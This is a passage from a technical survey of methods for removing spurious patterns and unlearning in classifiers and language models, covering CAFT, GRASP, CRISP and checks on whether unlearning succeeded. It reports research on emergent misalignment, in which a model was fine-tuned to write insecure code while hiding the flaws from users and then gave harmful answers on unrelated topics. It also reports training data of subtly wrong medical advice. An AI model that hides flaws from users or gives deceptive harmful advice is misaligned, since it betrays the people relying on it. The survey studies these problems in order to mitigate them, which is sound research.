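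SCR has serious problems as a measure of autoencoders. Chanin recorded it repeatedly while training four of them. With 500 latents removed, the score fell during training, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. With 10 removed, it still fell for two of the four. He also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so he could measure directly how well an autoencoder recovered them. With many latents removed, autoencoders that recovered the features better tended to score worse. Chanin concludes that nobody should use SCR to evaluate autoencoders.

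This weakens some of the evidence for better training methods. Brzozowski and Chung report that aligned training improved the SCR score on Pythia at every level of sparsity, but on Gemma only when more than about 110 latents were active at a time. Chanin estimates that two single-run scores must differ by at least 0.031 with 10 latents removed, or 0.086 with 500, before the difference is reliable.

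The benchmark also doesn't test whether a person would recognise an unknown shortcut, which is the part of SHIFT that matters most when there are no annotations. A probe for gender needs gender labels, so SCR measures how well an autoencoder separates a known shortcut from the task.

### Removing directions during fine-tuning

SHIFT corrects a classifier with one narrow task, but a chat model answers questions on any subject, and fine-tuning can change its behaviour far outside the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model to write insecure code without telling the user that the code was insecure. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions about ethics, history and personal matters, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

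Casademunt and colleagues responded in the same year with concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). The method uses principal components or a sparse autoencoder to find candidate directions in the model's activations. A person inspects them and chooses those that represent something unwanted. During fine-tuning, CAFT removes the chosen directions from the residual stream, the running vector of activations to which each layer adds its output. For a direction $\mathbf{h}$ of length 1, this is the P-ClArC formula with $\mathbf{z}$ set to zero, so every activation vector $a$ becomes $a - (\mathbf{h}^{\top} a)\,\mathbf{h}$.

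A weight that reads the removed direction receives no gradient, as with masking a mouth, so it keeps the value it had before fine-tuning. This is useful here because the model had not yet learned the unwanted behaviour at that point.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compare CAFT with their own method in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on the insecure code. Excluding incoherent answers, CAFT reduced the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 4.0% under ordinary fine-tuning to 0.5% with principal components and 2.4% with autoencoder latents. The task here is writing insecure code, and the share of insecure code on held-out programming prompts fell from 93.9% to 84.8% and 87.3%, respectively.

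Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that CAFT needs labels for the unwanted concept and that it removes directions unconditionally. The first objection is true only in a limited sense, since someone has to label a few directions but not the training examples. The second is more serious, because if the original model also uses a removed direction for something legitimate, fine-tuning has to proceed without it, and performance on the task may suffer.

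### Finding the unwanted factor in the weight change

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose an alternative called GRASP, short for gradient projection of associated spurious patterns. It finds the direction without an autoencoder and without anyone choosing it.

Their account of emergent misalignment begins with how the data came about. To produce the insecure code, Betley and colleagues had instructed another model to hide the flaws as a malicious programmer would, so every example combined the task with a malicious persona. When they presented the same kind of code as educational material, the misalignment did not appear. A model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ can be written as a mixture over the personas $p$ it might adopt:

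$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\, P(p \mid x).$$

Fine-tuning on data with a single persona raises that persona's probability $P(p \mid x)$ for every prompt, including prompts unrelated to programming.

GRASP works with LoRA, a common way to fine-tune large models. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a trainable matrix $\Delta W$ to it. Any such matrix is a sum of simple ones:

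$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

The vectors $v_j$ are directions in the layer's input, and the $u_j$ are directions in its output. The singular values $\sigma_j$ give the size of each term and are listed in decreasing order. The procedure has three stages.

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and keep the resulting $\Delta W$ for each weight matrix.
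2. Take the top singular vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$ of each $\Delta W$ as the unwanted factor.
3. Discard the fine-tuned weights and start again from the original model. At every step, remove the unwanted component from the gradient $g$ before updating the weights:

$$g \leftarrow g - (u_1^{\top} g\, v_1)\, u_1 v_1^{\top}.$$

For example, if $u_1$ and $v_1$ are both (1, 0), the projection changes the gradient

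$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{to} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The original weights may already have a component along $u_1 v_1^{\top}$. GRASP leaves it there but prevents the second fine-tune from adding to it. In practice, the second fine-tune still adds a little, because most training set-ups rescale the gradient after the projection. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues measured how much of each $\Delta W$ lay along the removed component in a model with 196 such matrices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average fell from 0.718 after ordinary fine-tuning to 0.015 with GRASP.

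### The assumptions and the bound

The top singular vectors could just as well represent the task, so the claim that they represent the persona needs justification. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat $\Delta W$ as proportional to the sum of the gradients $g_i$ from the $N$ training examples, and split each gradient into a spurious part $g_i^S$ and a task part $g_i^T$. They then make three assumptions.

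- **The unwanted factor is coherent.** It pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, so that $g_i^S = \alpha_i u_S v_S^{\top}$, and only the positive strength $\alpha_i$ varies. Its average is $\bar{\alpha}_S$.
- **The task is complex.** Its average gradient $\mu_T$ is spread about evenly over $r_T$ directions, as one would expect if insecure code includes many kinds of flaw. Individual examples vary around this average independently, with a typical size of at most $\tau$.
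- **The unwanted factor is surprising.** The original model does not expect the persona to accompany the task, so learning the combination takes large gradients. Formally, $\bar{\alpha}_S$ is much larger than both $\lVert \mu_T \rVert$ and $\tau/\sqrt{N}$, where $\lVert \mu_T \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $\mu_T$.

Write $t$ for $\lVert \mu_T \rVert / \sqrt{r_T}$. Under these assumptions, their first theorem states that

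$$|u_1^{\top} u_S| \cdot |v_1^{\top} v_S| \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{2t}{\bar{\alpha}_S} - \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a noise term of order $\tau / (\bar{\alpha}_S \sqrt{N})$.

The left side is 1 if the top singular vectors match the unwanted factor exactly and 0 if either one is perpendicular to it.

Without the noise, $\Delta W / N$ equals $\bar{\alpha}_S u_S v_S^{\top} + \mu_T$. Because the task is evenly spread, it contributes at most $t$ along any pair of directions, so the pair $u_S, v_S$ accounts for at least $\bar{\alpha}_S - t$ of the scaled weight change. The top singular vectors account for at least as much as any other pair, but for no more than $\bar{\alpha}_S c + t$, where $c$ is the left side of the theorem's inequality. So $\bar{\alpha}_S c + t \geq \bar{\alpha}_S - t$, which rearranges to the bound.

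Suppose the persona's gradient is four times as large as the task's and the task covers 25 directions. The middle term is then $2/(4 \times 5)$, or 0.1, so with enough data the product is at least about 0.9. More data reduces only the last term, because the middle term depends on the task and the persona.

The projection removes nearly all of the spurious gradient. A second theorem shows that it removes at most about $1/\sqrt{r_T}$ of the task gradient, or a fifth for a task with 25 directions.

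### When the assumptions fail

If the persona's gradient is only a fifth as large as the task's, the middle term in the same example is $2/(0.2 \times 5) = 2$. The theorem's lower bound on the product is then −1, which always holds. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the theorem implies nothing when no spurious factor dominates.

However, the algorithm has no such safeguard. It always finds a top pair of singular vectors and removes it. Suppose someone fine-tunes an English-speaking model to answer in French. The change is coherent, surprising and much the same in every example, so it would probably dominate $\Delta W$, and GRASP would remove the behavior the owner wanted to teach.

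Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest checking for a gap in the singular values. If one factor dominates, $\sigma_1$ should be clearly larger than $\sigma_2$, and the remaining values should decline gradually. The gap should also recur across layers, random splits of the data and successive checkpoints. If a factor has several dimensions, the gap comes later in the sequence of singular values, and an extended version of the theorem covers the directions before it as a group. They advise against relying on the theorem if there is no stable gap.

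In two of their three experiments, $\sigma_1$ averaged 2.3 and 2.8 times $\sigma_2$, and later values declined by factors of 1.1 to 1.4. They state that the insecure code model also had a gap but give no figures for it. As evidence, they report that removing the top component eliminated the misalignment and preserved performance on the task.

A gap in the singular values shows that something dominates the weight change, but not that it is unwanted. The French model would have a gap too. It would be useful to compare the singular values with those of a model fine-tuned on the educational version of the insecure code. If that model had a similar gap, the gap might be a normal result of LoRA training. The theory also describes a single large step, whereas real training takes many small steps and the gradients change along the way.

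An owner should therefore inspect the top directions before the second fine-tune, as Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also recommend. One way to do this is to compare the original and fine-tuned models' outputs on unrelated prompts. This requires some judgement about what counts as a problem, even though the method uses no labels.

### Three tests of GRASP

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues first tested GRASP on the insecure code. They asked each model eight general questions 100 times and had another language model grade the answers. The "labelled direction" in the table comes from the difference between the average activations for misaligned and aligned answers. Its results are a benchmark for judging how well GRASP finds a direction. All figures are percentages.

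| Method | Misaligned, incoherent answers excluded | Misaligned, all answers | Insecure code on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 59.1 | 93.9 |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5 | – | 84.8 |
| CAFT, autoencoder | 2.4 | – | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction, 1 pass | 0.6 | 1.0 | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3 | 9.8 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.2 |
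| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 92.3 |

With GRASP, the model gave no misaligned answers after two or three passes through the data. With the labelled direction, misalignment came back in the second pass, presumably because the model learned to represent the persona in other directions. Zero misaligned answers out of 800 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and the answers cover only eight questions.

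The headline figure of 98% of task performance kept by GRASP comes from dividing its 92.3% after three passes by the 93.9% reached after about two passes of ordinary fine-tuning. When both are compared after two passes, GRASP keeps 92%. The original model already wrote insecure code in 39.9% of cases, so it is fairer to measure how much of the gain from fine-tuning is kept. GRASP keeps 97% of that gain after three passes and 86% after two, compared with 83% and 88% for the two versions of CAFT. The missing CAFT entries suggest that its figures come from the earlier paper, so small differences between CAFT and GRASP may reflect different set-ups.

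In the second test, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 7,049 conversations in which an assistant gives subtly wrong medical advice in a friendly tone. They wanted the model to keep giving such advice on medical questions, as the dataset's instructions required, without becoming harmful elsewhere. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 2.7% to 0.5%, while adherence to the medical instructions stayed at 2.28 out of 5.

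To separate the effect of the direction from that of the projection, they also removed GRASP's direction from the activations during training, as CAFT does. This left 1.3% of the answers misaligned but raised adherence to 2.85. The difference between 0.5% and 1.3% is about 4 versus 10 answers out of 800, which could easily be chance. Removing the direction only when running the finished model reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but adherence fell to 1.18 and the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 general questions. The evidence for intervening during training is therefore stronger than the evidence for intervening on gradients in particular.

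The third test is the most realistic because people wrote the text. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues took 2,385 right-leaning documents and 1,022 neutral ones from a collection of financial advice on Reddit. They trained the same small model on them and collected 600 continuations on topics such as immigration and gun control. They scored right-leaning continuations as 1, left-leaning ones as 0, and neutral or mixed ones as one half. The average score was 0.336 for the original model, 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.397 with GRASP, so GRASP reduced the rightward drift by 55%.

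The financial advice was also better with GRASP than after ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 0.99 against 0.77 out of 5. But the original model had scored 1.69, so fine-tuning made the advice worse in both cases, and this test cannot show that GRASP preserves a useful skill. GPT-4o also judged the political slant of both the training documents and the continuations, so any bias in its judgement would affect both.

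### Deleting the documents instead

With the Reddit corpus, an owner could also use activations to choose which documents to delete. If a direction in the model represents political slant, projecting each document's activations onto it gives a score like the bias score for images, and a reviewer could read the highest-scoring documents first. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used similar scores only to choose layers for the comparison methods, by testing how well GRASP's direction separated 100 left-leaning documents from 100 right-leaning ones. They kept the whole corpus for training.

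Deletion has the same limits here as with portraits. Removing every right-leaning document would leave 1,022 of 3,407, which might be too few. In the insecure code dataset, every example has the malicious persona, so nothing would remain. Deletion is more promising for a pattern that appears in a small share of the data, but GRASP may not find it, because a rare pattern contributes little to the average gradient.

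### Unlearning a known topic

By design, GRASP cannot remove what the original model already had. Removing existing knowledge, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, requires another method. For this purpose, *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to guide changes to the model's weights.

CRISP needs two sets of texts, a target corpus on the topic and a retain corpus of harmless texts from the same field. For biology, each consisted of 5,000 research abstracts. CRISP first ranks the latents by how many more tokens activate them in the target corpus than in the retain corpus. From the top of this list, it keeps those whose total activation is also much higher in the target corpus:

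$$\rho_i = \frac{A_i(\text{target})}{A_i(\text{retain}) + \epsilon}.$$

Here $A_i$ is the sum of latent $i$'s activations over a corpus, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A latent for common scientific words would have a ratio near 1, so CRISP would leave it alone.

It then fine-tunes the model with three losses. The first penalises the chosen latents when they are active on the target corpus, which, unlike masking, trains the model directly against the unwanted response. The second keeps the activations on the retain corpus close to those of the original model. The third does the same for a few sentences about the topic, so the model can still write fluently about it.

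On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 68.3% to 30.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On ordinary biology, it fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. With an earlier method that shifts the whole activation vector, accuracy was 34.5% on the dangerous questions and 67.8% on the ordinary ones.

However, fluency fell from 1.24 to 0.77 out of 2. For cybersecurity questions on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the combined score that Ashuach and colleagues use fell from 52.6 to 49.0, so by their own measure the unlearning did more harm than good there.

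The corpora replace annotations. Collecting 5,000 virology abstracts is much easier than labelling each sentence, but someone has to know that virology is the target. Nobody could have aimed CRISP at the malicious persona before someone had noticed it.

Another approach leaves the weights unchanged. In *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) train a small detector on latents, using labelled examples of what to forget and what to retain. When the detector flags the unwanted topic during generation, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know". This preserves general performance well, since the original model handles everything the detector does not flag. But the knowledge is still in the weights, so anyone who can run the model without the detector can access it.

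### Turning latents into forgetting targets for robots

Most recently, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) extended the procedure to models that control robots, in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model sometimes closes the gripper on empty air, moves to the destination and opens the gripper there, as if it had been carrying the object. Lee and colleagues call this state hallucination.

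They trained sparse autoencoders with 4,096 latents on the activations for patches of the camera image. They then sorted the robot's attempts into successes without hallucination, failures with it, and other failures. For each latent and each region of the scene, such as the gripper or the target object, they recorded the highest activation during an attempt and averaged it over each group. The main part of the score for forgetting is

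$$s = \bar{m}_{\text{hallucinated}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{m}_{\text{success}} + \bar{m}_{\text{other failure}}\right).$$

A latent that averages 3 in hallucinated failures and 1 in both other groups scores 2. Two more terms favour latents that separate hallucinated failures from other failures and penalise those that accompany success. Some latents activated strongly around the hallucinated movements in different tasks and scenes, which suggests that they represent a recurring pattern rather than one unusual attempt.

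The five highest-scoring pairs of latent and region became targets for forgetting, and the five most closely associated with success became targets for retention. Fine-tuning lowered the activations of the forgetting targets on hallucinated failures and raised those of the retention targets on successes. The table shows the effect in two simulated environments, as a percentage of attempts. Gradient ascent, the comparison method, trains the network to predict the actions in hallucinated failures less accurately.

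| Network and environment | Measure | Original | Gradient ascent | Latent targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | Hallucination | 70.0 | 84.0 | 44.0 |
| | Task success | 26.0 | 0.0 | 58.0 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | Hallucination | 40.0 | 60.0 | 22.9 |
| | Task success | 41.9 | 4.8 | 54.3 |

Gradient ascent nearly destroyed the robot's abilities, probably because even a failed attempt contains many correct movements. Targeting latents was more selective. Hallucination fell to an average of 33.5% across the two environments when Lee and colleagues kept the image regions separate, but only to 45.8% when they pooled each latent's activation over the whole image. Hallucination was still common, and all the tasks involved picking up an object and putting it somewhere else.

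No one had labelled the latents in advance, but the method needs an outcome label for every attempt and a map of the regions in each image. The simulators supplied the maps, and Lee and colleagues drew them by hand for a real robot. This is closer to looking for the cause of known failures than to finding a pattern that nobody suspects.

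## Checking that the pattern's influence is gone

If a classifier has to forget the digit three, its owner can test it on threes and count how many it still recognises. A baldness classifier has no such score for mouths, because it only outputs "bald" or "not bald", and without annotations there are no mouth labels to score it against either. Xu and colleagues name evaluation as one of the three main challenges of feature unlearning and conclude that it needs further research. When they had no annotations, they relied on changes in accuracy and on gradient maps.

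### Changes in accuracy

Xu and colleagues expect unlearning a pattern to leave accuracy about the same if the pattern is unrelated to the classifier's task and to reduce it substantially if the pattern is related. The results for the baldness and smiling classifiers matched these expectations, but they are evidence of unlearning only if a failed attempt would have produced different results.

Accuracy would not show whether the influence of a pattern unrelated to the task is gone. It is also insensitive when one class is rare. If 2% of portraits show a bald person, a classifier that always answers "not bald" is 98% accurate, so even large changes in how well a model recognises baldness may barely affect its accuracy.

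When the pattern is related to the task, the masks or the high learning rate can lower accuracy even if the model has forgotten nothing. Accuracy can also stay steady after successful unlearning, because a smile shows in the eyes and cheeks as well as the mouth. Xu and colleagues do not quantify how closely either task is related to the mouth, so how far accuracy should fall is a matter of judgement.

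Correcting a classifier that relies on a spurious correlation can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on the test images. Suppose a classifier relies only on a watermark that matches the class in 95% of ordinary test images, so it scores 95%. After a successful correction, it uses valid evidence instead and is right 90% of the time. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 90% on ordinary images but rises from 50% to 90% on a balanced test set, where the watermark matches the class only half the time.

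### Guided backpropagation

The maps in Xu and colleagues' paper come from guided backpropagation. Like ordinary gradient mapping, this method works backwards from the output to the pixels, but it sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU, a common unit that outputs zero for any negative input. The maps are crisp and look convincing.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from output to input. Ordinary gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same even after all the weights were random.

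In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Their guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted plausible parts of the objects. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces strikingly similar pictures.

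*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how general this finding is, showing that the outcome of the random-weights test depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one was relevant to the task, guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for a trained network and gave a visibly different map for a network with random weights. The maps can therefore depend on the weights. But a portrait is probably closer to the images in the original test, because one face fills most of the picture.

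Xu and colleagues interpret the missing mouth as a sign that their scheme does not use the mouth for fine-tuning, but what it shows depends on which portraits they used for the maps. Their interpretation suggests that they used the masked ones. A map that mostly traces the edges in its input will have no mouth if the input has none, whatever the network has learned, so the original classifier might produce much the same map.

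Maps of whole portraits would be more informative. If the mouth showed clearly in the original classifier's map but not in the unlearned one's, the weights would probably have changed in a way that matters. An owner who wants visual evidence should use ordinary gradients on whole portraits and compare the maps from the original classifier, the unlearned one and one with random weights.

### Changing the pattern in test images

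A more direct check is to repeat the image edits used to test a discovered pattern, such as giving each test portrait another person's mouth, and see whether the predictions change. This insertion test requires some cutting and pasting but no labels for the training data.

Any edit can disturb a classifier, so the test needs a control. Let $f(\mathbf{x})$ be the predicted class of image $\mathbf{x}$, let $\mathbf{x}_s$ be the image with the pattern changed, and let $\mathbf{x}_c$ be the image with an equally large change elsewhere, such as a patch of cheek from another portrait. The classifier's reliance on the pattern is roughly

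$$R = P\big(f(\mathbf{x}_s) \neq f(\mathbf{x})\big) - P\big(f(\mathbf{x}_c) \neq f(\mathbf{x})\big).$$

Suppose that new mouths change 30% of the original classifier's predictions and new cheeks change 4%, which gives a reliance of 26 percentage points. If the figures after unlearning are 6% and 5%, the reliance is 1 point. With 400 portraits, the standard error of that difference is about 1.6 points, so the true reliance could still be around 4 points.

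Counting changed predictions can miss a weaker influence. If a new mouth raises the probability of "smiling" from 0.10 to 0.35, the classifier still predicts "not smiling". The owner should also record the average change in probability.

The test must use whole portraits, because the classifier will be used on whole portraits. A classifier fine-tuned on masked ones may do well on them and still respond to a mouth as it did before. This happens in the simple model of masking in which the mouth's weight receives no gradient, and an insertion test would reveal it.

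Low reliance shows that the classifier does not use the pattern in the form and setting tested. It might still respond to a smaller watermark or one in another corner, so the edits should cover the range of sizes and positions found in real images. The test also does not show whether the network still detects the pattern internally.

### Whether the network still represents the pattern

A network no longer uses a pattern when changing the pattern has no effect on the predictions, and no longer represents it when the activations carry no information about it. A network can stop using a pattern that it still represents by ignoring it in the last layer.

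To test whether the model still represents the pattern, the owner can label a few hundred images by whether they contain it, train a probe on the model's activations for some of them, and test the probe on the rest. All the images should come from one class, as when estimating a direction.

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used probes to test networks that had unlearned whole classes. They froze each network's features (the activations just before the last layer) and trained a new linear classifier on them with images of all classes, including the forgotten one. The table shows percentage accuracy on the forgotten class after networks unlearned one class of CIFAR-10 or of CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. "Output" is the network's own accuracy. The random-label method trains the network on the forgotten images with wrong labels, and SalUn does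 the same but updates only the parameters that matter most to those images. NegGrad+ raises the loss on the forgotten images while keeping it low on the others.

| Network | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.98 | 94.02 | 74.40 | 75.00 |
| Retrained without the class | 0.00 | 77.35 | 0.00 | 85.20 |
| Random labels | 0.00 | 92.49 | 0.00 | 79.00 |
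| SalUn | 0.00 | 92.57 | 0.00 | 77.80 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 | 67.09 | 0.00 | 67.20 |

All three methods look perfect by output accuracy, yet after random labelling on CIFAR-10 the probe recovers nearly the original accuracy. Gao and colleagues explain this as a misalignment between the features and the last layer. In a well-trained classifier, the features of each class cluster around their average $\mu_k$, and the last layer's weights for that class, $w_k$, point in the same direction. Assuming that the averages stay fixed and are equally spaced, they prove that unlearning class $k$ by raising its loss turns the weights around:

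$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

The cosine similarity between $w_k$ and the features of class $k$ is then −1, the lowest possible value. Every other class has a higher similarity, so the network never predicts class $k$ for that class's training images. The features themselves have not changed, so a new last layer with weights along $\mu_k$ would classify these images correctly again.

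The proof assumes that the features don't change, so it cannot show that this happens in practice. The experiments are more convincing. When Gao and colleagues allowed the unlearning methods to update only the last layer, which leaves the features unchanged, most had about the same output accuracy as when they updated the whole network. SalUn, for example, scored 0% on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class both ways, and its accuracy on the other classes was 93.4% with the last layer alone and 93.2% with the whole network. Output accuracy therefore cannot show whether unlearning has changed a network's features.

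But a high probe score doesn't prove that there is leftover influence. The retrained network had never seen the class, yet its probe accuracy was 77% on CIFAR-10 and 85% on CIFAR-100, because features learned from other classes transfer to the missing one. On CIFAR-100, all three unlearned networks scored below the retrained one. The clearest evidence of leftover influence is the 15-point gap between random labelling and retraining on CIFAR-10.

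The same is likely true of pattern features. A classifier trained only on faces without mouths still needs filters for edges and skin, and a probe could probably use these to tell open mouths from closed ones. The owner should therefore compare the probe score with the score for a suitable reference network rather than with 50%.

Gao and colleagues propose replacing the last layer's weights with the average features of each class, so that a method can't succeed by turning the weights around. They claim that this consistently brings probe accuracy well below that of retraining, but in their results for one CIFAR-10 class it does so for only three of the five methods. With random labels, probe accuracy was still 85.7%, and the network still correctly classified 80.7% of the supposedly forgotten images.

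### Restoring the old activations

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for leftover information by putting some of the original network's activations back. They took a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection, fine-tuned it on ten classes, and applied 12 unlearning methods to one of those classes. With a sparse autoencoder, they selected 20 latents for birds in CIFAR-10 and 40 for petrol pumps in ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Turning these latents off in the original network lowered accuracy on the corresponding class by 83 to 99 percentage points and barely affected accuracy on the other classes.

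For each image of the forgotten class, they then moved the selected latents in the unlearned network towards their values in the original one:

$$\hat{h}_j = h_j^{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\big(h_j^{\text{original}} - h_j^{\text{unlearned}}\big).$$

If the rest of the network now recognised the class, they concluded that unlearning had only suppressed it. After random labelling, accuracy on birds rose from 0% to 100% at each of the three layers they tested. After SalUn, it rose to between 63% and 96%. After EU-K, which resets layers of the network, it stayed at 0% at all three layers.

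These figures probably overstate how much information remained in the unlearned networks. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula copies the original values. Jang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 10, so a latent that is 0 in the unlearned network and 2 in the original becomes 20. The information about the bird comes from the original network, so an unlearned network could pass the test even if its earlier layers had lost all information about birds. The test mainly shows that later layers still respond to that information.

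The opposite error is also possible if EU-K reset only layers after the one under test. The earlier layers would still represent birds, but the reset layers would not respond to the restored values. A probe on the earlier layers would show whether this happened. Running the restoration with $\alpha = 1$ and with unrelated latents would also make the results easier to interpret.

The retrained network could also be restored, to an accuracy on birds of 96% to nearly 100%. The retraining started from the pretrained network, which had probably already learned about birds. If an owner builds a classifier on someone else's pretrained model, retraining from that model removes the influence of the owner's data but not what the model had already learned.

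### The retrained reference

Both experiments need a reference network to represent successful unlearning. For a pattern feature, the closest substitute is a new classifier trained from scratch on the same masked images. If the fine-tuned classifier behaves like this one in insertion tests and probes, fine-tuning has worked about as well as retraining on those images would have.

That doesn't guarantee the pattern is gone, because both classifiers share any errors in the marking. If a fifth of the watermarks are still visible, both can learn from them. Both can also learn from the shape of the holes. The comparison tests the fine-tuning step, while insertion tests cover the whole procedure.

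One retrained classifier is not enough as a reference, since training with a different seed gives different activations. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained ten networks without one class of CIFAR-10 and used the differences among them as a reference range. They compared networks by centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 when two networks have the same pattern of similarities between images. On images of the forgotten class, pairs of retrained networks scored between about 0.78 and 0.84. Networks produced by the seven unlearning methods they tested scored at most 0.63 against the retrained networks, and the original network scored 0.58.

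Every method fell outside the reference range on all six of these measures, except for one method whose results on two measures were inconclusive. An eleventh retrained network, included as a control, was within the range on five measures and inconclusive on the sixth. Yong and colleagues stress that a result inside the range means only that these measures detected no difference, so it does not prove forgetting.

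Comparing an unlearned network with a retrained one can also show that unlearning removed too much. Dolgova and colleagues used eight methods to remove 20% of CIFAR-100 from small vision transformers, then froze the features and trained a new last layer to recognise flowers. The retrained networks reached 90.3% accuracy and the original ones 89.7%, but those unlearned with random labels reached only 75.5%. Restoring features that the retrained networks had and the unlearned ones lacked recovered much of the lost accuracy in the method the researchers examined most closely. An owner who plans to reuse a classifier for other tasks should therefore test it on more than its original task.

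Retraining ten classifiers may take more computation than the owner hoped to save by unlearning. Retraining a few smaller classifiers on a sample of the data takes less, and the owner can use them to test whether the procedure works before applying it to the full model. Three classifiers give only three pairs to compare, against 45 for ten, so the range they produce is rough.

### Whether the pattern comes back

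Owners often continue to train their models, which can quickly restore reliance on a pattern that the network still represents but no longer uses. If the network still has an activation for the watermark, a single change in the last layer can bring the reliance back, whereas training has to rebuild that activation if the earlier layers have lost it.

To test for this, the owner briefly fine-tunes a copy of the unlearned classifier on unmasked images and repeats the insertion test every few steps. If the pattern still predicts the class, some reliance on it will return in any network, so how quickly it returns matters more than whether it does. To judge the speed, the owner needs to fine-tune a retrained classifier on the same images for the same number of steps and compare the two.

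Yong and colleagues ran such a comparison with five images of the forgotten class. They counted passes through the data until a network recognised 90% of test images from that class. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached 90%, after 44 to 48 passes. Networks unlearned with SSD, a method that shrinks the weights most important to the forgotten data, needed 25 to 35 passes, which suggests that some information had remained.

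However, speed alone can mislead, so the test should also track accuracy on the ordinary task. Another method, SCRUB, took only four or five passes, but by then the network recognised none of the other classes. It may have learned to give the same answer to everything.

A forgotten item can return even when later training is unrelated to it. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026), the researcher erased facts one after another from small language models. In one model, a fact about the Eiffel Tower became more probable again after two unrelated erasures. The negative log-likelihood of the right answer fell from 8.91 to 4.85, which means its probability rose from about 0.01% to 0.8%, compared with 95% before the fact was erased. The recovery was small, and the evidence comes from one fact in two models, but it is a good reason to repeat the checks after each later update instead of relying on a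 certificate from the day of the unlearning.

### What bias correction and privacy requests need

A bias is usually corrected once the classifier stops using the pattern, so insertion tests and accuracy on balanced groups are the right evidence. Whether the pattern remains in the representation matters only if someone will train the classifier further or reuse its features.

In *SoK*, a review of unlearning for language models, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish between methods that aim to remove knowledge and methods that aim to suppress its effect on the output. They suggest that suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge, but that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal for privacy requests. Probing a trained model cannot settle what the European regulation requires of it, because that is a legal question.

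For a privacy request, a pattern can reasonably count as "no longer represented" if the network represents it no better than a network that never learned from it. Requiring a probe to score no better than chance is too strict, since even retrained networks fail that test. A probe that detects open mouths in new portraits shows only that the network has general information about mouths. To check whether it has kept anything about the people in its training set, one can compare its responses to their mouths with its responses to strangers' mouths.

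### A small annotated test set

Most of these checks become easier with a few hundred labelled images. For two classes and one pattern, a good start is 100 images from each of the four combinations of class and pattern presence. The measured accuracy in each group then has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. At five seconds an image, labelling all 400 takes about 35 minutes.

The owner can use the set to calculate the missing score for the feature. If the classifier does much better when the pattern appears with its usual class than when it doesn't, the classifier probably still relies on the pattern. The owner can also calculate the two bias measures that Xu and colleagues used for annotated features. Demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in how often the classifier gives a positive answer. Equalized odds difference is the larger of two gaps between groups,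 one in the true positive rate and the other in the false positive rate.

Finding the images can take longer than labelling them. If one image in a hundred has the pattern, a random sample would need about 10,000 images to include 100 examples. The marking can suggest candidates, but then the test set will contain few of the cases that the marking misses. Adding examples found in other ways, or made by pasting, reduces this problem. None of the images should come from the training data.

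A practical order of work is:

1. Before unlearning, decide whether the aim is to stop the classifier from using the pattern or also to remove what it learned, and set the largest reliance that is acceptable.
2. Label the small test set and record the original classifier's accuracy in every group.
3. Run the insertion test on whole images, with control edits, before and after unlearning. If the original classifier shows no reliance, later results cannot show that unlearning reduced it.
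4. Check accuracy on the ordinary task, and treat a fall or a steady score as a measure of side effects rather than of forgetting.
5. If the classifier will be trained further or the request concerns privacy, train several reference classifiers on the masked data and compare probe scores.
6. Fine-tune copies of the unlearned and reference classifiers on ordinary images, and compare how fast the reliance returns.
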